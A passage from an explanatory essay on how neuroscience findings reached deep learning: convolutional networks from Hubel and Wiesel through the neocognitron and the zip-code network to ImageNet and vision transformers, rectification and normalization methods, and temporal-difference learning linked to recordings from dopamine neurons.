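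Fukushima matched each layer of the neocognitron to a stage in Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. For the higher stages, which they had not described, he relied on monkey recordings published in 1972 and 1978, in which some cells responded to triangles or the silhouette of a monkey's hand in almost any position. He knew that the hierarchy was not entirely correct, since some complex cells receive signals directly from the lateral geniculate body, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

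### The zip-code network

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined the layout of feature detectors with backpropagation. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) used 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. Contractors had already found the zip codes and separated the digits, and the group scaled each digit to 16 × 16 pixels.

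The first hidden layer has 12 "feature maps", which play the same role as Fukushima's planes. Each map has 8 × 8 units, and each unit sees a 5 × 5 patch of the image. The size of the layer works out as follows:

- Units: 12 × 8 × 8 = 768
- Connections per unit: 25 inputs plus one threshold constant, or 26
- Total connections: 768 × 26 = 19,968
- Free parameters: 12 × 25 shared weights plus 768 separate constants = 1,068

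If every unit had taken input from the entire image, the layer would have had 768 × 257, or 197,376, connections, each with its own weight to learn. Limiting units to small patches cuts the number of weights to about a tenth, and sharing weights cuts it by a further factor of almost 19.

Backpropagation needs one small change to work with shared weights. It computes the slope of the error for every connection as usual, then adds up the slopes of all connections that share a weight. Training on a digit with a stroke in the upper left therefore improves the detector for that stroke everywhere in the image.

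Neighboring units in a map take input from patches two pixels apart, so the map records a feature's position only coarsely. The network has no separate C-layers. A second hidden layer of the same type combines features from the first. Two fully connected layers follow, and the last has one unit for each digit. The network has 64,660 connections but only 9,760 free parameters.

After 23 passes through the training set, the convolutional network misread 102 of the 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%. A fully connected network with 40 hidden units misread 8.1%, although it had slightly more free parameters (10,690). The placement of the parameters therefore probably mattered more than their number.

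An error rate of 5% is too high for sorting mail, but a machine can pass doubtful cases to a person. The network had to reject 12.1% of the test digits to reach 1% errors on the rest. This figure is a little optimistic because the group set the rejection threshold using the same test digits. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reported 1% errors with about 9% rejected. Both results come from real mail, so the working date is 1989, as it was for backpropagation.

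Judging by its citations, the zip-code paper owes less to biology than its reputation suggests. LeCun and colleagues cite Fukushima's neocognitron and a 1987 model of reading by Michael Mozer for the principle of detecting local features and combining them into larger ones. They credit weight sharing to Rumelhart and colleagues, who had used it to tell a T from a C in any position. They say they used both ideas because a network with fewer free parameters should do better on new examples. They mention biology when they discuss the results, noting that some of the learned filters closely resemble known feature detectors. They noticed this resemblance after training, so it cannot have guided the design. The receptive-field finding therefore reached the zip-code network mostly through Fukushima.

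LeCun later acknowledged the connection more openly. In lecture slides, LeCun (2010) called the general design the "Multistage Hubel-Wiesel Architecture" and put the neocognitron and the convolutional network under that heading. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) described convolutional networks as biologically inspired. These statements came two decades after the zip-code network, but they are consistent with the 1989 citation of Fukushima.

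### From digits to photographs

Convolutional networks did well on handwriting throughout the 1990s. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, compared them with other methods on a standard set of digits and found them the most accurate. Banks used a system based on them to read checks, so if the criterion is commercial use, image recognition was working in the 1990s.

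Photographs of ordinary objects were much harder, and most computer vision researchers used hand-designed features. On a panel in 2008, LeCun said that speech and handwriting recognition had settled on an architecture but that image recognition was only about to do so. He called the popular systems shallow compared with the visual cortex and predicted that the field would converge on the Hubel-Wiesel design, with learned features.

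His prediction came true within four years. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its annual competition asked programs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it made an error if all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network with rectified units and response normalization, which they had trained on about 1.2 million photographs. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

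The winning figure came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error rate was 16.4%, still almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Within two or three years, nearly all the leading entries were convolutional networks, so 2012 is a reasonable date for the start of wide use.

### Dates and lags

The lags depend on which of Hubel and Wiesel's papers counts as the finding.

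| Step | Years since 1959 | Years since 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model: neocognitron, 1980 | 21 | 18 |
| Working: zip-code network, 1989 | 30 | 27 |
| Wide use: ImageNet result, 2012 | 53 | 50 |

The 1959 paper reported small oriented receptive fields but no complex cells, so 1962 is the better starting date for the idea of alternating layers. The idea took about 20 years to become a model, 30 to produce working image recognition and 50 to become standard.

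The model date is the least certain of the three. Fukushima published preliminary reports in 1979, and LeCun dates the work that led to the neocognitron from 1971. Some of the biological findings also reached the model much faster than the table suggests. The monkey recordings were two to eight years old when Fukushima used them for the upper layers.

### Did the design contradict the biology?

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, accepts that studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks. But he argues that the networks contradicted the recordings by treating all the units in a feature map as shifted copies of one another. The simple cells recorded in 1959 varied. Some had a narrow center and broad flanks, some a broad center and narrow flanks, and others only two regions. Their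 fields ranged from about 4 to 10 degrees across. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel published further evidence, from monkeys, that fields grow larger with distance from the center of gaze. Gershman points out that the false assumption was useful because it allows the units to share weights.

Part of this objection is weaker than it looks. Variety alone does not contradict the design, because a convolutional layer has many filters and each can have a different shape. The neocognitron had 24 planes per layer for this reason. The range of sizes in the 1959 paper also mixes cells from the center and the edge of the visual field. Hubel and Wiesel's own explanation of complex cells requires several simple cells with the same kind of field in staggered positions, like Fukushima's planes on a small scale.

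But Gershman is right that the brain lacks copies across the whole image, which are very different from copies within a few degrees. Evidence for this predates the 1974 study he cites, since Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1962 that fields are smaller near the center of gaze. A brain would also have trouble keeping distant copies identical while they learn. A computer can store one number and use it in 64 places, but each synapse has its own strength, and no known mechanism keeps thousands of them equal.

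Fukushima admitted in 1980 that nobody knew whether real synapses develop this way. As indirect support, he cited experiments on fish and amphibians in which severed connections between the eye and the optic tectum, a visual center in the brain, grow back in an orderly pattern. If half the tectum is missing, the entire retina connects to the remaining half. He later said in Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* that this regrowth inspired him to use a "seed cell" from which a network with shared connections could develop. So biology may have inspired weight sharing too, but only loosely, because an orderly map from eye to brain does not imply that cells at different points on it detect the same features.

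One of LeCun's earlier experiments, also published in 1989, helps to show how much of the networks' success came from the part borrowed from neuroscience. In *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*, he trained several small networks on 320 digit images and tested them on 160 others. A fully connected network with one hidden layer got 87% right. A network with two hidden layers of local fields and no weight sharing got 88.5%. With weight sharing in one layer the score was 94%, and with sharing in two layers 98.4%.

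On such a small test, the gain from local fields is only two or three images, which could easily be chance. Sharing weights helped much more, although the networks that did so also had more connections. This favors Gershman's view that weight sharing, the biologically doubtful assumption, contributed most of the improvement. The part borrowed from neuroscience was still useful, because a filter has to be local before a network can apply it in many places, and the increasingly complex features of the higher layers also come from the hierarchy.

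Engineers might well have arrived at a similar design without the recordings from cats' visual cortex. LeCun and colleagues mention that their previous system already used convolutions, with coefficients they had laboriously designed by hand. They also discuss Alexander Waibel's speech-recognition network, which had about 18,000 connections but only 1,800 free parameters. It shared weights across time instead of space, because a sound can occur at any moment, just as a stroke can occur anywhere on an envelope. That reasoning requires no knowledge of the visual cortex. The recordings probably led to the layered design some years earlier than it would otherwise have appeared, but nobody can say how many.

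### Vision transformers

Since 2020, engineers have shown that a network can recognize images without much of what they borrowed from neuroscience. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. Even in the early layers, each patch can draw on information from every other patch, not just its neighbors, and the network learns which ones matter.

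When trained on the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million images, this vision transformer did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on about 300 million images, it matched or beat the best convolutional networks. Building in local receptive fields therefore helps when data are scarce, but a network can learn a substitute if it has enough data.

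The vision transformer kept weight sharing, although Hubel and Wiesel's data contradicted the idea of identical feature detectors across the visual field. It processes every patch with the same weights, and its first step is mathematically a convolution whose filter moves one full patch at a time. It dropped the local fields and the hierarchy that came from their work.

Convolutional networks remained competitive when engineers updated them. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that performed about as well as the transformers of its day. A Google DeepMind group reported in 2023 that convolutional networks matched vision transformers on ImageNet when trained with similar amounts of computation.

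The largest vision models of 2025 and 2026 usually use transformers, as do the parts of chatbots that read images. Convolution is still common in smaller and faster systems, such as those that detect objects in live video. The main model in Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, is a vision transformer with about seven billion parameters. Meta also trained smaller convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt, to imitate it for use on devices with limited computing power.

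## How did rectification and divisive normalization reach deep networks?

The layout of a convolutional network determines which inputs each unit receives, and the unit then turns their weighted sum into an output. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 did this in two steps that resemble the behavior of neurons in the visual cortex. It set negative sums to zero, which engineers call rectification, and then divided each result by a measure of the activity of nearby units. Rectification is still in use, often in a smoothed form. Engineers dropped the division from leading networks within about three years and adopted other kinds of normalization, which have a much weaker link to the brain.

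### The rectifier

A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. A neuron that receives more inhibition than excitation is silent, and further inhibition changes nothing. Once the input passes the threshold, stronger input produces faster firing. The simplest function with this shape is the rectifier:

f(x) = max(0, x)

Rectification turns inputs of 3, 0.5 and −3 into outputs of 3, 0.5 and 0. The all-or-none unit of 1943, with its threshold at zero, gives 1, 1 and 0, so it doesn't distinguish the strong input from the weak one. The logistic function gives about 0.95, 0.62 and 0.05. Its outputs for strong inputs are close together, and they never reach 0 for negative inputs.

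The mathematician Alston Householder used a function with the same shape as the rectifier in 1941, in equations for networks of nerve fibers. Fukushima (1969) used it in a layered network for vision in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, more than a decade before his neocognitron. The network's elements gave no output below a threshold and responded in proportion to their input above it. Fukushima wrote that the visual systems of the cat and the monkey had suggested the design, and he intended it as a first step toward a machine that reads handwriting. He chose the connections himself, so the network did not learn.

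The neocognitron also had rectified cells, but most engineers who took up backpropagation in the 1980s preferred smooth, S-shaped functions. The rectifier has a corner at zero, where the slope that backpropagation needs is undefined. Even the 1989 zip-code network, which drew on the neocognitron, used an S-shaped function whose output could be negative.

Models of the brain continued to use rectification. In *Digital selection and analogue amplification coexist in a cortex-inspired silicon circuit*, Hahnloser, Sarpeshkar and colleagues (2000) built an electronic ring of 16 excitatory neurons with one inhibitory neuron at its center. Each excitatory neuron's output was a current that could not be negative. When two equally strong stimuli arrived far apart on the ring, the circuit responded to one and completely suppressed the other, but its response still grew in proportion to the strength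 of the stimuli. The group attributed this combination to rectification, because silent neurons drop out of the feedback loops and the remaining ones act as an ordinary amplifier. They wanted to explain the cortex and didn't train the circuit.

### Rectified units in trained networks

Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University, including LeCun, brought rectification back to image recognition in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009). They compared ways of building a two-stage network and found that rectification combined with local normalization mattered more than anything else they varied. They explained that without rectification, a filter gives a positive output for an edge that is dark on the left and a negative one for an edge that is dark on the right. If the next step averages neighboring outputs, the two cancel and the network misses both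 edges. They mainly used the absolute value, which keeps both kinds of edge. A single neuron doesn't compute an absolute value, though two rectified neurons with opposite preferences can do so together.

Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derived max(0, x) mathematically. They replaced each on-or-off hidden unit in a network with an infinite stack of copies. All the copies have the same weights, but each has a higher threshold than the last, so a stronger input turns on more of them. An input of 3 turns on about three copies on average. The expected number is very close to log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the rectifier, and a rectified unit with some added noise approximates the stack with little computation. Nair and Hinton mention biology only briefly, calling the stacked units "far more interesting as models of real neurons" and also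 more useful in practice.

They tested the units on pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds. With one hidden layer of 4,000 units, the error rate was 17.8% for rectified units and 23.0% for on-off units. Pre-training, in which the network first learns features from pictures without labels, reduced these rates to 16.5% and 18.7%. The comparison somewhat favors rectified units because an on-off unit can't pass on how strong its input was. Convolutional networks had already reached an error rate of 7.2% on a sharper version of the same pictures.

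Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) made the strongest appeal to biology, in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*. They called rectifying units "an even better model of biological neurons" than the logistic function. They cited estimates that only 1% to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at the same time, and evidence that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate, so a rectifier describes their usual range well. They also objected to the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, the S-shaped function that many engineers then preferred. If a pattern excites a tanh unit, the opposite pattern produces an equally strong negative output, and neurons don't have this symmetry.

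Their main experiment compared three functions on four sets of images. Softplus is log(1 + eˣ), the smooth curve that Nair and Hinton had derived. Without pre-training, the networks made these errors on test images:

| Images | Rectifier | Tanh | Softplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.43% | 1.57% | 1.77% |
| Small photographs | 50.86% | 52.62% | 53.20% |
| Distorted characters | 32.64% | 36.46% | 35.48% |
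| Toys | 16.40% | 19.29% | 17.68% |

The gains were modest, but rectified networks hardly needed pre-training, which had seemed nearly essential for deep networks since 2006. The rectifier's sharp corner at zero also did no harm. When Glorot and colleagues sharpened the softplus curve in steps until it became a rectifier, the error on the pictures of toys fell at every step.

Rectification helps mainly by preserving the error signal during backpropagation, which multiplies the signal by a unit's slope at every layer. The logistic function's slope is at most 0.25, so over ten layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1, so only the weights change the signal. This explanation follows from calculus and doesn't depend on any facts about the brain.

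Details of the 2011 experiments also count against biological realism as the explanation. Glorot and colleagues tried a rescaled version of a standard model of a neuron's firing rate, which levels off at high input because a neuron has to recover after each spike. It did worse than the functions in the table. In the rectified networks, between 68% and 83% of the hidden units were inactive on average. In a separate test on digits, accuracy began to fall once about 85% were inactive, well below the estimated 96% to 99% of neurons that are inactive in the brain.

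The ImageNet winners adopted rectified units, an idea they took from Nair and Hinton's paper, because they speed up training. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted 2017), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that a small rectified network reached a given training error six times faster than the same network with tanh units. Speech researchers followed within a year. Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013), in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, found that replacing logistic units with rectified ones made training faster and simpler and improved results on new recordings. Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, reported a gain of two percentage points over S-shaped units on 300 hours of telephone conversations.

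Maas and colleagues also tried a "leaky" rectifier, which outputs a small negative number for a negative input, and it worked about as well as the standard rectifier. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier that outputs about −0.16 for an input of −1. Firing rates can't be negative, but engineers have dropped this constraint with no apparent loss of performance.

Neuroscience influenced the early history of rectified units, since Householder and Fukushima were both describing nerve cells. It contributed less to their revival, when biology was one of several arguments for using them. The function would surely have appeared without neuroscience, because statisticians were already using it to fit curves, under the name "hinge", by 1991.

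### Division by the neighbors' activity

Hubel and Wiesel's account of simple cells treats each cell as adding up the light in its receptive field. By the early 1980s, physiologists knew this account was incomplete. Duane Albrecht and David Hamilton reported in 1982 that the responses of cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys level off as a pattern's contrast, the difference between its light and dark parts, increases. That year, Concetta Morrone and colleagues found that a cell's response to its preferred stripes drops when another set of stripes crosses them, even if the cell does not respond to the second set alone.

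A simple ceiling on each cell's firing rate cannot explain the leveling off. If it did, a cell that prefers vertical stripes would reach the same ceiling for slanted stripes at high contrast and could no longer tell them apart. Real cells keep their preferences. David Heeger proposed an explanation in *Normalization of Cell Responses in Cat Striate Cortex* (1992): each cell's response is its own input divided by a constant plus the pooled activity of its neighbors. Leaving out a factor that sets the maximum rate, the formula is:

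Rᵢ = Dᵢⁿ / (σⁿ + D₁ⁿ + D₂ⁿ + …)

Dᵢ is the input to cell i, and the sum runs over all the cells in the pool, including cell i. σ is the constant, and n is an exponent that is usually near 2. The following example uses two cells, with σ = 5 and n = 2.

| Inputs | Divisor | First cell | Second cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 5 | 25 + 100 + 25 = 150 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 20 and 10 | 25 + 400 + 100 = 525 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
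| 10 and 0 | 25 + 100 + 0 = 125 | 0.80 | 0 |

Doubling the contrast doubles both inputs but raises both responses by only 14%. The first cell still responds exactly four times as strongly as the second, because its input is twice as large and the inputs are squared. The pair therefore conveys the same information about the stripes at either contrast. The last row reproduces the effect of crossed stripes. When nothing excites the second cell, the first cell's response rises from 0.67 to 0.80, although its own input hasn't changed.

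Matteo Carandini and Heeger gathered evidence for the same formula in *Normalization as a Canonical Neural Computation* (2012). The formula fits recordings from the fruit fly olfactory system, the retina and several areas of the cortex, though different circuits probably carry out the division in different places. Heeger's earlier paper had used division to account quantitatively for cortical recordings, but the idea was older. The neocognitron's S-cells already divided their excitation by a term that grew with the root mean square of the activity in their patch.

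### Local response normalization

Jarrett and colleagues had included a local division in 2009 and credited models from computational neuroscience with inspiring it. Three years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave their network a step called local response normalization:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

Here a is a unit's rectified output, b is its normalized output, and S is the sum of the squared outputs of units at the same position in five adjacent feature maps, including the unit's own. They described the step as "a form of lateral inhibition inspired by the type found in real neurons", one of the clearest statements of influence in this history.

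The resemblance to the cortex is only approximate. The divisor is about 1.7 when the units' outputs are near zero, and it rises to 2.8 only when S reaches 20,000, for example when all five outputs are near 63. The formula therefore restrains very large outputs but has little effect on small ones. The feature maps are also stored in an arbitrary order, and a unit's neighbors are just the maps next to its own in that order.

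Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that response normalization lowered the five-guess error rate by 1.2 percentage points and the one-guess rate by 1.4. On a smaller set of photographs, it cut the error from 13% to 11%. Two years later, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), by Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford, reported no such benefit in an 11-layer network. The five-guess error was 10.5% with normalization and 10.4% without it. Normalization also used extra memory and time, so they left it out of their deeper networks. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the networks differed in depth, filter size and training, but they do show that the benefit was not general.

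### Batch and layer normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google introduced batch normalization in 2015. Networks train on small batches of examples, and the method standardizes each unit's input over the batch:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(v + ε), then y = γx̂ + β

The mean μ and variance v come from the same unit's inputs for all the examples in the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, which let it restore any scale and offset. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to stop the distribution of a layer's inputs from drifting as the layers below it learn, and they built on older advice to standardize a network's inputs before training. With batch normalization, one of their image networks reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. They also removed local response normalization from that network because they found that batch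 normalization made it unnecessary.

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalization in 2015, argued that it speeds up training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. That explanation has held up less well than the method. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately made those distributions unstable by adding drifting noise after batch normalization, and the networks still trained well.

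Batch normalization works poorly with very small batches and is awkward in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Jimmy Ba, Jamie Kiros and Hinton therefore proposed layer normalization in 2016. It uses the same formula but computes μ and v from all the units in a layer for a single example. Transformers adopted it in 2017. Many large language models now use a variant from 2019, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the layer's activity without subtracting the mean. Its inventors mainly wanted to save computation.

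The inputs from the table above illustrate the differences. In this example, a layer has two units and a batch has two images, one faint and one with twice the contrast. The calculations below omit ε, γ and β.

| | Faint image, units 1 and 2 | Strong image, units 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 10 and 5 | 20 and 10 |
| Divisive normalization | 0.67 and 0.17 | 0.76 and 0.19 |
| Batch normalization | −1 and −1 | 1 and 1 |
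| Layer normalization | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

Batch normalization keeps differences between images but removes those between units, and layer normalization does the reverse. Like layer normalization, the cortical formula keeps differences between units, but its constant σ also preserves a little of the difference between images.

### Adoption or independent invention?

Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) says the discovery of normalization in the cortex "motivated various normalization stages in artificial networks". That is true of the networks of 2009 and 2012. The essay offers no evidence that the discovery motivated the later methods, which have become far more important.

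The best case for a common origin is that batch, layer and divisive normalization can be written as a single formula, as Ren, Liao and colleagues showed in *Normalizing the Normalizers* (2016). In this formula, a unit subtracts the mean of one group of activities and divides by √(σ² + the mean square of a group of centered activities). The groups can span the examples in a batch, the units in a layer or the unit's near neighbors. σ is essentially zero in standard batch and layer normalization but can be larger in the divisive normalization used to describe cortex.

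The framework also led Ren and colleagues to add the cortical constant σ to batch and layer normalization, together with a penalty that keeps most activities small. Accuracy on small photographs improved consistently. Their version of divisive normalization matched batch normalization in convolutional networks and beat it in recurrent networks and in sharpening low-resolution images. Part of the gain may come from the penalty, but the test suggests that engineers had still overlooked something useful in the cortical formula 24 years after Heeger published it.

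A shared formula doesn't show that one method came from another, and Ren and colleagues wrote theirs after all three methods existed. Ioffe and Szegedy rejected a cortical alternative, divisive normalization. They cited a 2008 paper by Siwei Lyu and Eero Simoncelli that applied it to images, and objected that normalizing within a single example discards the absolute scale of the activity. Batch normalization also doesn't match the cortical mechanism, because a neuron cannot compare its response to one scene with its responses to dozens of others at the same moment.

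Layer normalization is harder to classify. It pools over units, as the cortex does, and Hinton, who helped develop it, had also worked on the 2012 network that used lateral inhibition. But it pools over an entire layer, its outputs can be negative, and its stated purpose was to fix problems with batch normalization. Both methods are better described as independent inventions than as adoptions from neuroscience, though "independent" here doesn't imply that the inventors were unaware of the biology.

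### Transformers without normalization layers

Experiments in 2025 raised doubts about whether transformers need to pool activity at all. Zhu and colleagues noticed that layer normalization in trained transformers often acts like an S-shaped curve, which passes moderate values almost in proportion and flattens extreme ones. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), they replaced each normalization layer with a function they called Dynamic Tanh:

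DyT(x) = γ × tanh(αx) + β

The network learns α, γ and β. With α = 0.5, an input of 0.2 gives about 0.1 and an input of 20 gives almost exactly 1, before γ and β are applied. The function transforms each number separately, without computing a mean or variance, so one unit's activity doesn't affect its neighbors'. The modified transformers performed as well as the originals or better. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark paper on small language models, interprets the result as a sign that normalization helps mostly by squashing extreme values.

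*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) describes a large search for a better function of this kind. The best function it found, Derf, uses a similar S-shaped curve from statistics and outperformed layer normalization, RMSNorm and Dynamic Tanh on images, speech and DNA sequences. Derf's advantage seemed to come from generalizing better to new data, not from fitting the training data more closely.

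Another 2025 paper, *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, derives a replacement for layer normalization from its formula. The resulting function belongs to a family that divides a number by the square root of a constant plus the number's square, which is Heeger's kind of division with a pool containing only the unit itself. It handles extreme values more like layer normalization than Dynamic Tanh does. So the leveling off that Albrecht and Hamilton measured has a useful counterpart in transformers, but the competition between neighbors, which made the cortical finding distinctive, may be unnecessary there. These functions are too new to have displaced layer normalization and RMSNorm, which the paper describes as the most widely used methods.

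### Dates and lags

The neuroscience finding behind rectification dates from 1926, when Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman reported that a nerve fiber fires faster as its stimulus grows stronger. Firing rates cannot be negative by definition, so that fact needed no discovery. A reasonable date for the arrival of both rectification and divisive normalization in deep networks is 2009, when Jarrett and colleagues used them to recognize objects in photographs.

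| Mechanism | Finding date | Model date | Working date | Wide-use date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectification | 1926 | 1941 | 2009 | 2012 |
| Divisive normalization | 1982 | 1992 | 2009 | 2012, until about 2015 |

Rectification took 83 years to get from the finding to its working date, and divisive normalization took 27. The 83-year figure depends heavily on which finding is chosen. Glorot and colleagues defended the rectifier with evidence that cortical neurons rarely fire at their maximum rate. Counting from that evidence, which dates from around 1995, the lag is only 14 years, but the evidence came long after Fukushima's network and cannot have inspired it.

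The 40 years from Fukushima's network to the working date are harder to dispute. A rectifier needs less computation than the S-shaped functions that engineers used in the meantime. Slow computers therefore do not explain why engineers preferred those functions, but they may explain why few people trained networks deep enough for the difference to matter.

Divisive normalization took 17 years to go from model to working date. Counting batch normalization as its adoption would move the date of lasting wide use to about 2015, 33 years after the finding. But that would credit neuroscience with a method whose inventors had considered the cortical version and rejected it.

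## Did the theory of dopamine and reward travel from AI to neuroscience?

The theory mostly traveled from AI to neuroscience. Computer scientists had published the central algorithm for learning from reward by 1988, and neuroscientists used it in the 1990s to explain recordings from dopamine neurons. But the computer scientists could draw on a long line of experiments on animal behavior, and people still disagree about how much those experiments influenced the algorithm.

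### Blocking and surprise

If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when the light comes on. Suppose an experimenter then plays a sound with the light and still delivers the food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes how the rat still expects food after the light but learns nothing about the sound. The psychologist Leon Kamin reported this effect, known as blocking, in 1969. Pairing alone can't explain it, because food has followed the sound every time. The usual explanation is that animals learn when something surprises them, and the food doesn't surprise the rat because the light already predicts it.

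In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this explanation into a formula:

ΔV = α(R − ΣV)

V is how strongly a cue predicts food, ΣV is the total for all the cues present, R is the amount of food that arrives, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose R is 1 and α is 0.5. After long training with the light, the light's V is 1. When the sound is added, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the sound's V stays at 0. If the rat had never encountered either cue, the error would be 1, and each cue's V would rise by 0.5.

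Sutton and Barto point out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987) that the engineers Widrow and Hoff described this rule first, in their 1960 learning procedure for networks.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats each trial as a single event, so it can't represent when the food will come. It also fails to explain secondary conditioning. Once a rat expects food after a light, it will begin to respond to a sound played just before the light, even if no food follows. But the rule gives an error of 0 − (1 + 0) = −1, so the sound's prediction of food should fall below zero.

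### Temporal-difference learning

In late 1979, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore Harry Klopf's idea that single neurons seek reward. In 1981 they published a real-time model of conditioning in which learning depended on how much a unit's output changed from one moment to the next.

Sutton (1988) worked out the general theory in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. His main example is a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional way to learn is to wait until Saturday and compare every earlier forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference (TD) method instead compares each forecast with the next one, so by Tuesday it has already raised its forecast for days like Monday.

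Sutton uses a board game to show that learning from a guess can be better than learning from the outcome, even when the outcome will soon be known. A player reaches a new position, and from there a familiar one that has led to defeat 90% of the time. This time the player happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes rates the new position as a winning one, while a TD method rates it as bad. The TD rating is the better guess because it draws on all the earlier games that passed through the familiar position.

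Sutton also connected the new methods to the old Widrow-Hoff rule. He described a family of methods that differ in how far back each correction reaches. At one extreme, each change in prediction corrects all the earlier predictions equally, and a simple version of this method makes the same total weight changes over a sequence as the Widrow-Hoff rule but uses less memory. At the other extreme, each change corrects only the prediction just before it.

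For rewards, the error that drives learning is:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, and V and γ are still the estimated value and the discount. The learner then moves V(now) by a fraction of δ. If the prediction was right, the reward plus what the learner still expects equals what it expected a moment ago, so δ is zero.

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and, after a pause, a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. The learner starts with all values at zero, corrects each value by half the error, and does not discount future rewards (γ = 1). Nothing predicts the light, so the value just before it stays at zero.

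| Trial | Error at light | Error at start of pause | Error at juice time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 11, no juice | 0.99 | 0.01 | −1.00 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and the pause gains a value of 0.5. On the second, the pause is better than expected, which gives the light a value of 0.25. Over further trials, the error moves backward until nearly all of it occurs when the light comes on. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, a negative error appears when the juice was due.

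TD learning also handles secondary conditioning. A light that already predicts food has a high value, so its arrival produces a positive error, and a sound that comes before it gains value even if no food follows.

### Recordings from dopamine neurons

Researchers had linked dopamine to reward long before they had a theory of what dopamine neurons compute. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong dopamine's action on other cells. Rats with an electrode in the dopamine pathways will press a bar to stimulate themselves, often choosing this over food. These facts implied that dopamine mattered for reward, and many people took the simple view that the neurons signal reward itself.

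Wolfram Schultz's group in Fribourg, Switzerland, recorded from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of awake monkeys. *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) summarizes the main experiments. In one, from 1990, a monkey reached into a covered box that sometimes held a piece of apple. More than 80% of the neurons fired a burst of spikes when the monkey's hand touched the food. They didn't respond to the reaching movement, to an empty box or to a bare wire where the food would have been.

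The pattern changed when a signal came before the food. After training in which the door of the box opened before each reach, 77% of the neurons fired when the door opened and did not respond to the touch of the food. In 1992 the group saw the same shift in monkeys that pressed a lever for juice after a light came on. In 1993 they reported that when a monkey pressed the wrong lever and got no juice, the neuron's firing dropped below its usual rate at the time the juice would have come.

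These observations correspond to the first, tenth and eleventh trials in the table above. The last is the most informative. Schultz and colleagues note that the drop came more than a second after the light, with no other signal in between, so some part of the brain must have kept track of when the juice was due. A neuron that responded only to reward would not have changed its firing at that moment.

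A subtler test of the idea used two lights. The first showed the monkeys which lever to press, and the second signaled when to press it. The neurons responded to the second light when it came after a random delay of 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, but not when it always came exactly one second after the first. The second light predicted juice in both tasks, but its arrival gave the monkeys new information about when the juice would come only when the delay was random.

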